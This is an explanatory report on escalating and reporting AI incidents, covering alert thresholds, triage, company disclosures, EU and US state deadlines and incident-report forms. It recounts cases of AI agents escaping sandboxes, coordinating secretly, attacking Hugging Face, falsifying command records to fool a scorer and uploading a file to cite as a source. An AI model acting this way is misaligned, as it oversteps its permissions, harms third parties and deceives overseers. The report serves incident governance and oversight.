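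Public records contain too few AI incidents to set good baselines, and developers hold the large datasets. Until someone pools those datasets, each company will in effect choose its own baseline.

### The cost of broad mandatory triggers

The Frontier Model Forum worries about the opposite mistake, that overly broad mandatory triggers will discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily.

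This conflicts less with Gomez and colleagues' position than it first appears. Their list of events that require escalation before harm has only three entries. A near-miss leads to an alert, which is closer to the sharing that the Forum has in mind. The Forum's objection also concerns duties to report to governments, so it gives a company no reason to keep its internal triggers narrow. (A company might still fear that a long internal log will turn up in a lawsuit.)

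The main disagreement is about whether companies will volunteer what they know. Gomez and colleagues think developers see most hazards first and have the least institutional incentive to report them, so reporting should be mandatory. Events in 2026 give their view some support. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. Outsiders can't tell whether the Forum's members warned one another privately in the meantime.

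The Forum cites aviation as a source of lessons, and international aviation rules require near-misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle. AI rules could similarly require companies to report near-misses confidentially, with a guarantee that the report alone can't lead to a fine. This would address much of the Forum's concern, but it wouldn't change the volume of reports, which depends on where each company sets its threshold.

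### A threshold for escalating

How sure should the on-call lead be before she escalates? Call the probability that an alert is a real incident *p*, and the loss if nobody acts *L*. If she does nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. Escalating costs *C* whether or not the incident is real, and it averts a share *r* of the loss. The expected total is then *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Escalating is better when

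*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

If waking people and investigating costs $2,000, an incident would cost $5 million, and escalating averts half of that loss, the threshold probability for escalating is 2,000/(0.5 × 5,000,000) = 0.0008, or 0.08%. The lead should escalate even if about 1,249 of every 1,250 such alerts turn out to be nothing. Most people's instincts are far less cautious than this, so it is better to calculate the threshold in advance and give the lead a rule.

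The formula helps to explain the kinds of trigger, although the numbers are invented. If the possible loss is $5 billion, the threshold falls below one in a million, so any credible sign is enough, which is the reason for having an always-escalate list. Accumulated signs can also justify escalation by raising *p*, the probability of a real incident. Suppose *p* starts at 0.001%, and each of several independent signs is ten times as likely in a real incident as otherwise. One sign raises *p* to about 0.01%, still below the original threshold, and a second raises it to about 0.1%, which is above it. Staff who each see only one sign would therefore be right not to escalate, even though the company should escalate based on the signs together.

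Two of the inputs are easy to get wrong. A company may count only its own losses. If $4 million of the $5 million falls on outsiders such as the bookkeeping firm, leaving them out raises the threshold fivefold, to 0.4%. The share of the loss that escalation can avert also shrinks with time. If the lead waits until morning and that share falls to 5%, the threshold rises to 0.8%. The formula would then seem to justify not escalating the alert, even though the delay itself had made escalation less worthwhile.

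### A thousand alerts a day

The threshold applies to each alert separately, and a large developer gets many alerts. Suppose its agents complete a million runs a day, two of which are real incidents. Its monitor detects 90% of real incidents and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other runs. It therefore produces an average of 1.8 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so about 0.18% of alerts are real.

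Every alert therefore passes the 0.08% threshold, so by that rule the lead should escalate all of them. That would cost about $2 million a day. If each escalation takes ten hours of staff time, it would also require about 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts, and the developer has 30. In practice, those 30 would start skimming, and a real incident would wait in the queue behind hundreds of false ones. Each escalation would then cost more and avert a smaller share of the harm, so the original threshold would no longer apply.

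Cheaper checks can come first. For example, an automated check might cost $1 per alert and pass 95% of real incidents but only 2% of false alarms. A person would then review each alert that passed, which would take 15 minutes and cost $50, and would pass 95% of the remaining real incidents and 10% of the remaining false alarms.

| Stage | Alerts entering per day | Real incidents among them | Share real | Cost per day |
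|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 1,002 | 1.80 | 0.18% | About $1,000 |
| Check by a person | 22 | 1.71 | 7.9% | About $1,100 |
| Full escalation | 3.6 | 1.62 | 45% | About $7,200 |

The total is about $9,300 a day, and the lead's team handles three or four escalations that have a fair chance of being real. The two checks discard 0.18 real incidents a day, which at these values means about $440,000 a day in losses that escalation would have averted. This is much less than the $2 million saved. But counting the incidents the monitor misses, a real incident goes unescalated every two or three days.

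Events on the always-escalate list should skip the checks. Somebody should re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts, because otherwise nobody will learn how often the checks are wrong. The automated check shouldn't use a model closely related to the monitor's, or the 95% figure may not hold.

Pausing a run also needs a separate, lower threshold. If a pause costs $100 in wasted computing and averts the same share of the loss, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.004%. The developer could automatically pause every run that raises an alert, for about $100,000 a day, and use the checks to decide which ones to resume.

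Real alert volumes may be much lower than in this example. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. The company also said that the monitor had caught every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but it leaves out any cases that both the monitor and the employees missed. The monitoring also concentrated on coding work, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in research evaluations, where OpenAI had paid less attention to reading agents' reasoning.

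### What companies disclose about their own triggers

Companies have published little about their triggers, and even less about the threshold values they use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades developers, compared their practices in late 2025. It found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, but its published answer doesn't give the thresholds.

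The Chinese developer Z.ai gave a fuller answer. It reported a written emergency plan with a threshold for activating it, a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster and at least one live drill in the previous year. It also said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. These are the company's own claims, and it has not published a value for its threshold either.

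Anthropic and Google DeepMind had instead made commitments that depend on what a model can do. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its ASL-2 safety standard. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. An agent's escape from a sandbox would trigger neither commitment unless the escape also led the company to reassess the model.

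OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack is more specific. It confirms the 30-minute response time that people often attribute to the company, but there are two 30-minute periods. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. After a page, responders have another 30 minutes to dismiss the alert or pause the activity. In the worst case, an agent could continue for an hour after the monitor first flagged it.

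The rule about pausing is the better of the two because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June the burden was apparently on whoever wanted to pause. Both periods are targets, though, and OpenAI hasn't published how often it meets them.

In August, OpenAI was still working on its list of severity triggers, which would include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of other companies' security controls. The message board would have met the coordination trigger in May. OpenAI also planned thresholds for misalignment that appears during training, to decide whether staff should contain it at once, correct it during the run or deal with it before the next run.

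In September OpenAI added a separate process for deciding what to tell the public. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on the 16th with six case reports, any employee may flag an incident, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation. In one of the cases, from October 2025, a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it.

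Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify someone outside the company, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. An incident like the bookkeeping firm's would probably go on the slow track. The firm shouldn't have to wait for that process, so the duty to warn the firm needs a separate trigger and deadline.

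## Reporting deadlines and when they start

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States set deadlines for telling governments about an incident, ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. The deadline depends on where the developer does business, what kind of harm occurred and when the company counts as knowing about it. None of these laws sets a deadline for telling a victim such as the bookkeeping firm, though data-breach laws or a contract may.

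### The European Union

The EU AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. A company that trains large language models will mostly deal with Article 55.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where it happened. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

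These deadlines are not yet a practical concern. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so a provider can plan for it to start on the same dates.

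Article 55, which already applies, requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay", but it doesn't give a number of days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

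The law firm summary act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines for an initial report:

| Type of harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

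A theft is more urgent to report than a death, probably because authorities can still limit the damage from a stolen model or a failing power grid.

After the initial report, the company sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It may report several similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. This could suit a company that finds that the same weakness caused a dozen small escapes.

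A company that hasn't signed the Code still has to report without undue delay, but it has no agreed number of days to cite if the AI Office thinks it was slow. The Office has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, a year after the duty began.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have laws on frontier developers, the companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The reporting duty applies to all frontier developers, including those with annual revenue below the $500 million threshold for a "large" developer. California's legislature noted that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks one day, which might require further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

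All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, gives four kinds:

1. Somebody accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
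2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

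A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

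A developer therefore probably doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights to any of the three states if nobody is hurt, but under the EU Code it has five days to report the same theft to the AI Office.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. They can submit these reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

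New York allows much less time. From 1 January 2027, the reporting section of the state's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) identifies the state office that receives the reports as DIGIT, which the Act created to monitor incidents and enforce the law. The Act also has a section on rulemaking authority (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026), so developers should also check for rules, which could add detail that the statute leaves out.

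Illinois also allows 72 hours and requires the developer to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

All three states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer finds that an incident of this kind could soon kill or seriously injure somebody, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The developer still has to file the ordinary report, and police have no reason to forward the emergency report to Cal OES.

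The states exempt the reports from public-records requests, which should make companies somewhat more willing to file them. The public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. But California's attorney general or Cal OES may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, so a developer should assume that different officials will compare what it told each of them.

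### When a company counts as knowing

The rules differ in what starts the clock as well as in how long it runs.

| Rule | Recipient | Ordinary deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Awareness of the incident; the provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness that the company's model was involved |
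| California SB 53 | Cal OES | 15 days | Discovery of the critical safety incident |
| New York RAISE Act | State office | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief |

A company has some control over when it formally determines that an incident has occurred. If the reporting clock started only then, each extra week of analysis would postpone the deadline by a week, and an investigation that never reached a conclusion would postpone it indefinitely.

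New York's alternative starting point prevents most of this. The 72 hours start once the company has facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe an incident has occurred, even if no one has signed a finding. Illinois uses only this test. California's term, "discovering", is vaguer, and a company could argue that it had discovered some odd behaviour but not yet a critical safety incident.

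European rules can require a report before anyone has proved that the AI system caused the harm. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death or an infrastructure failure is enough. Proving causation can take months, so if a hospital patient dies after a model gives a wrong dose, the developer can't wait for the inquest before reporting the death.

Companies have reasons to want more time before reporting. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. In Illinois, failing to report can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but a large developer might fear a lawsuit or a delayed product launch more than these penalties.

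The laws can also discourage companies from investigating. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for it, the company gains by doing a poor one or none. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid incident reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file. They add that training may reward models for misleading the people who test them or investigate incidents. If so, even a company that wants to report promptly could reach the wrong conclusion.

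None of the state laws settles whose knowledge starts a reporting deadline. At OpenAI, an internal team knew about the agents' message board in May, but the leaders of the July response did not. A regulator could reasonably treat the team's knowledge as the company's, because otherwise a company could delay its deadlines by keeping its executives uninformed.

The choice of starting point can move a deadline by weeks. Suppose a 72-hour rule had applied to OpenAI last summer and covered what its agents did. On 27 June, on-call staff saw agents using a shared server to reach other systems. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs, and on 20 July OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The report would have been due on 30 June, 22 July or 23 July, depending on which event the rule counted from. The 30 June report would probably have been the most useful of the three, because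 the attack on Hugging Face hadn't happened yet.

As a precaution, a company can log both when anyone there first had the relevant facts about an event and when it decided what those facts meant. RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software, lists the first of these among the questions a company should be able to answer later. The company should calculate its deadlines from the earlier time. All three state laws let it amend the report if the facts change.

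### The Hugging Face breach under California law

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes an agency spokesperson saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

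Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so three of the four kinds of critical safety incident did not apply. The fourth, deception, has several conditions, and the breach had to meet all of them to qualify. Arnold and Llerena examined these conditions in July and found each one uncertain.

The first question is whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to finish the task. Wijk and colleagues have since found falsified command records in some transcripts, which strengthens the evidence for deception. But the agents were apparently testing ways to fool the automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor.

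SB 53's exception for evaluations covers those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, tests whether a model can exploit security flaws. Arnold and Llerena note that nothing suggests OpenAI designed it to see whether agents would attack a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exception when it reports that SB 53 "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation.

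The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the breach was too far removed from mass injury or damage on that scale. There is a fair argument that the breach met the condition, because the law requires the incident to demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, not to cause one. The definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and about 700 agents had just done both. Snow's reading is defensible, but he gave it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, and the case for reporting has become stronger since.

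Besides the breach, SB 53 also didn't cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta or the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents, according to Mission Local. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI has now asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

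Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. They don't want every report to be fast. A company dealing with something like the Hugging Face breach could send a short notice first and the details after containing the incident. This seems workable. The state reports are so brief that a wider definition would add little work for companies, and the agencies' added workload would depend mainly on how many trivial events companies reported.

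### The same breach under EU law

OpenAI reported the breach in Europe. In July, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed an incident report with the AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirmed on 18 September.

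The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which doesn't require an injury or $1 billion in damage. Agents that steal another company's production secrets easily fit this category. Under the Code's test, OpenAI became aware of its model's involvement on 20 July, so its initial report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI had told the Commission and the public by 21 July, but the Commission hasn't said when the formal report arrived.

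Whether the law required that report is less certain. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches as such. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

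Whether the Act covers the companies' tests is also disputed. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers think this exempts the companies' tests. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, which supports their argument. However, act legal notes that the Code's reporting commitments apply throughout a model's life, and an agent loose in a third party's production systems is hard to describe as a laboratory test. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI's report was voluntary.

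Euractiv found that OpenAI had filed no report about the German wiki or about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly.

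Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission. On 7 September, ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) linked the wiki to an incident report from OpenAI, quoting a Commission spokesman who confirmed that a report had arrived. Euractiv's later account is more specific, so the spokesman probably meant the Hugging Face report. In the unreported wiki incident, according to ABC Color, researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. Whether the incident is "serious" depends on whether one counts the damage or the number of agents that exceeded their limits.

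The AI Office is testing how far its powers extend. By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. Euronews, as cited by Constantin, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's attacks after the Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Developers should therefore expect questions even if they report early, and may also receive them if they don't report.

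### Federal reporting in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so federal reporting of AI incidents is partly voluntary and partly unsettled. The White House tried to speed up reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The government's new Super Intelligence Force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm.

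"Immediately" could mean as soon as an alert arrives or only once somebody has confirmed it, and a false alarm doesn't warrant a call to the White House. The demand came from a task force rather than Congress, so no statute sets a deadline or a penalty for ignoring it, though a developer that did so would risk angering the administration.

At its first formal meeting, a few days after making the demand, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. NIST, the NSA and CISA published the Key Practices the next day. Hoefer, writing on 3 November, says the task force is looking at incidents involving advanced models in general, including jailbreaks, while the guidance focuses on agents that cross their operator's limits. Until Michael's process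 exists, a developer could reasonably use the contacts in the guidance and ask the task force where else to report.

Cybersecurity reporting to CISA has a firmer legal basis. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives covered organisations 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties depend on a CISA rule that defines who is covered, so a developer needs to check whether the rule is in force and whether it covers them. The bookkeeping firm probably wouldn't be covered, but a cloud provider whose machines the agent used might be, which is another reason to warn the provider quickly.

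The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require certain large AI developers to report serious safety incidents, among other duties. RadarFirst expects the bill's definitions, thresholds, deadlines and any override of state laws to change as it moves through Congress.

A federal law could replace some state reports even if it didn't override state law. California, New York and Illinois each allow a developer to comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities. Illinois would accept only a federal system that also requires independent audits. Under the state laws, both statutes and guidance documents can qualify, but voluntary guidance like the Key Practices is unlikely to count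 as equally strict.

### One theft and its deadlines

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code learns that thieves have copied the weights of its frontier model. The thieves used the model to take over a warehouse's controls, and a machine crushed a worker's arm. The developer confirms all of this at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, and the thieves still have the model.

This hypothetical case meets the definitions in all three states because the theft resulted in bodily injury. In Europe, it counts as both a serious cybersecurity breach and serious harm to health.

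| Deadline | Rule | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | 24 hours, in all three states, if the thieves could soon hurt somebody else | Police or a public safety agency |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | 72 hours, New York and Illinois | The New York office; the Illinois agency and attorney general |
| Saturday 6 March | Five days, EU Code, for the theft | AI Office |
| Tuesday 16 March | 15 days, California | Cal OES |
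| Tuesday 16 March | 15 days, EU Code, for the injury | AI Office, unless the first report covered it |

If CISA's rule covers the developer, its 72-hour deadline also falls on Thursday morning. The voluntary SAFE scheme has periods of four business days and 30 days, which would end on Friday 5 March and Wednesday 31 March if counted from the same Monday.

How a rule counts time can change these dates. Periods in hours run through nights and weekends, so a developer that learned of the theft at 09:00 on a Friday should have its New York report ready by 09:00 on Monday. For periods in days, California's general rule leaves out the first day and counts the last, which makes the deadline 16 March.

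The European deadline of 6 March is less certain because it falls on a Saturday. Under a 1971 EU regulation on time limits, a period in days that ends on a weekend is extended to the end of the next working day, which would be Monday 8 March. But that regulation governs EU legal acts and may not apply to the Code, which is voluntary, so it would be safer for the developer to file by Friday. Time zones can also shift the deadline by a day. When it is 16:00 on 1 March in San Francisco, it is already 2 March in Brussels, so it is safest to count from the earlier date.

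The starting time could matter more than any of this. Suppose an analyst had received a police email with the same facts at 17:00 on Friday 26 February, but nobody senior had read it until Monday. On a strict reading of the New York and Illinois laws, the 72 hours would end at 17:00 on Monday, eight hours after the executives first heard of the theft. The five days under the Code would end on Wednesday 3 March.

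A later event can add a reporting duty without extending an earlier deadline. If the worker died on 3 March, the Code's ten-day limit for a death would run to 13 March, but the report on the theft would still be due on 6 March. The developer would include the death in that report or send an update.

The simplest plan is to prepare one statement of the facts for the 72-hour deadline and adapt it for everyone else. California's later deadline is no reason to wait, since the developer will already have told two other states. If the developer files the EU report on Friday 5 March, the first four-week update is due on 2 April. If it resolves the incident on 16 April, the final report is due by 15 June.

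## What an incident report should contain

A developer that must report to several authorities can save time by collecting the facts once, on a form that covers what all of them need. No official form does this completely. The EU's Code of Practice and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, each list what to report. Two research papers add fields for AI agents and a way to handle facts that are still uncertain. Combining these four sources gives a form with 13 fields, most of which a developer can at least start to fill in on the first day.

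### Four lists with different purposes

The Code has nine items, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. A company reports, to the best of its knowledge:

1. the start and end dates, or the best approximations
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. what material is available on the model's part in the incident
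6. what the company has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed
9. any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near-misses

The initial report covers items 1 to 7, and the root cause and the patterns can follow later. If the company doesn't have some of the information yet, it has to note that in the report. The European Commission published a template based on this list on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The lawyers at act legal say one would expect the template to have a field for the report's stage (initial, intermediate or final), which suggests it has none.

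The OECD's list is longer but less demanding. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including an incident database and a portal for product recalls, and cut them to 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date and the name of the AI system are optional. That is sensible for a member of the public, who may not know which model a website uses, but much too loose for a developer. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more fields mandatory.

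*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing forms and presents a new template based on five principles. Reports should be *iterative*, with a stage and a case number that link the reports on one incident. They should be *pragmatic*, so the initial report covers only what a reporter can reasonably know. They should be *epistemically transparent*, marking how certain each entry is. The questions should be *unambiguous*, and the reports should be *analysable*, in a format that software can read.

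*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) focuses mainly on the causes of incidents, which it looks for in the agent's design and training, its circumstances (such as a web page with hidden instructions) and its handling of the task (such as overlooking an important input). The paper also distinguishes what a report should contain from what the developer should keep for investigators who ask.

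| Field | EU Code | OECD | Sidhu and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report identity and stage | No | Title only | Yes | No |
| Reporter and contact | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dates | Start and end | First occurrence, optional | Start, detection and end | Timestamps in logs |
| Model and version | Yes | Optional | Yes | Yes, with run settings |
| Permissions and tools | No | Autonomy level, optional | Autonomy and connected tools | Yes, in the most detail |
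| What happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Redacted logs |
| Harm and affected parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Causes | Yes, later | Yes | Suspected causes | Yes |
| Containment | Yes | Optional | End date only | No |
| Evidence held | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Similar events | Yes, later | No | No | No |
| Notifications made | No | No | No | No |
| Help requested | Recommendations to authorities | No | No | No |

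All four cover the system involved, what it did and why. None has a field for who the developer has already notified, so a regulator couldn't tell from the report whether the bookkeeping firm knows about its server. They also omit the date the developer became aware of the incident, although many legal deadlines run from that date.

The Commission's form may cover slightly more than the Code. Sidhu and colleagues report that it includes a date of detection as well as start and end dates. They also mention an EU database ID and a serial number, which would suit a product better than a large language model. Those fields may come from the separate draft form for high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

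### A form with 13 fields

The table below combines the four lists and adds what they leave out. The split between initial and later reports is partly a judgement, and a particular law may require some fields sooner.

| Field | Needed in the initial report | Can follow later | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report identity and stage | The developer's case number; whether the report is initial, follow-up or final; time sent | The recipient's case number; a list of changed entries | To link reports on one incident and avoid counting it twice |
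| Reporter and return contact | A name or role; a phone number that doesn't depend on the affected systems | Deputies and lawyers | To put questions to the developer without alerting an intruder |
| Dates | When the event began, when somebody or something detected it, when the company became aware | When the agent stopped, when its access ended, when the company repaired the harm | To check deadlines and see where time went |
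| Model, version and deployment | Exact model and version; whether it was in testing, internal use or public release | Run settings, recent changes, links to documentation | To find other copies and group related incidents |
| Permissions and tools | The accounts, network access and tools the agent had | Tool versions; how the agent got any further access | To judge what else it could have reached |
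| What happened | Observed actions in order, with a source for each | A fuller timeline; interpretation, in a separate box | To understand the event without adopting the developer's theory |
| Harm and affected parties | Type of harm, who suffered it, an estimate of the scale | Confirmed numbers, costs, lasting effects | To set priorities and find people who need a warning |
| Suspected causes | The best current guess, or "unknown" | Root-cause analysis | To warn others with the same weakness |
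| Containment and current state | Whether the event continues; what the developer has stopped; what it doesn't control | Permanent fixes and the decision to restart | To decide whether to act tonight |
| Evidence held | A list of logs, who holds them and when they expire | Redacted extracts; access for investigators | To request that the developer keep them, and to check the account |
| Similar events and near-misses | Any the company already knows of | Results of a search through past records | To spot a pattern |
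| Notifications made | Whom the company has told, when, and whom it still has to tell | Replies and later notifications | To close gaps and compare accounts |
| Help requested | What the recipient could do now, or "none" | Wider recommendations | To know what action the developer wants |

Several of these fields are harder to fill in than they look. For example, the "end date" on the Commission's form could mean the day the company fixed the system, the day the harm stopped or the day somebody repaired the harm, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Their own template uses the date the system returned to normal. That works for a faulty chatbot, but the developer's agent could be back to normal hours before the bookkeeping firm has changed its passwords. Under the Code, an incident isn't resolved until the company has also taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related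 risks. A report is clearer if it records these dates separately.

An incident report should state the model's version because one model name can cover many variants. OpenAI had to correct its first account of which model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

An agent's permissions and tools often explain an incident better than its model does. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that was allowed to log in to a computer over the network and changed its settings until the computer no longer worked. Readers would learn very little about how that was possible from a report that named only the language model.

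The developer should list affected people even if they never used its product. The Commission's form focuses on users, according to Sidhu and colleagues, while the OECD's options include children, trade unions and the general public. An OECD article, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, describes a man from Atlanta who was harmed by facial recognition software without being its user. He spent ten days in jail after it wrongly linked him to a handbag theft in Louisiana.

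The contact field has to allow for people who don't want to give their names, for example by accepting a role and a return address instead. The template by Sidhu and colleagues has starred fields for a surname, first name and affiliation, which is reasonable for a company filing a legal report but would put off an employee reporting her own employer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats reporters' anonymity as one of seven basic choices in designing a reporting system.

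### Keeping facts apart from interpretation

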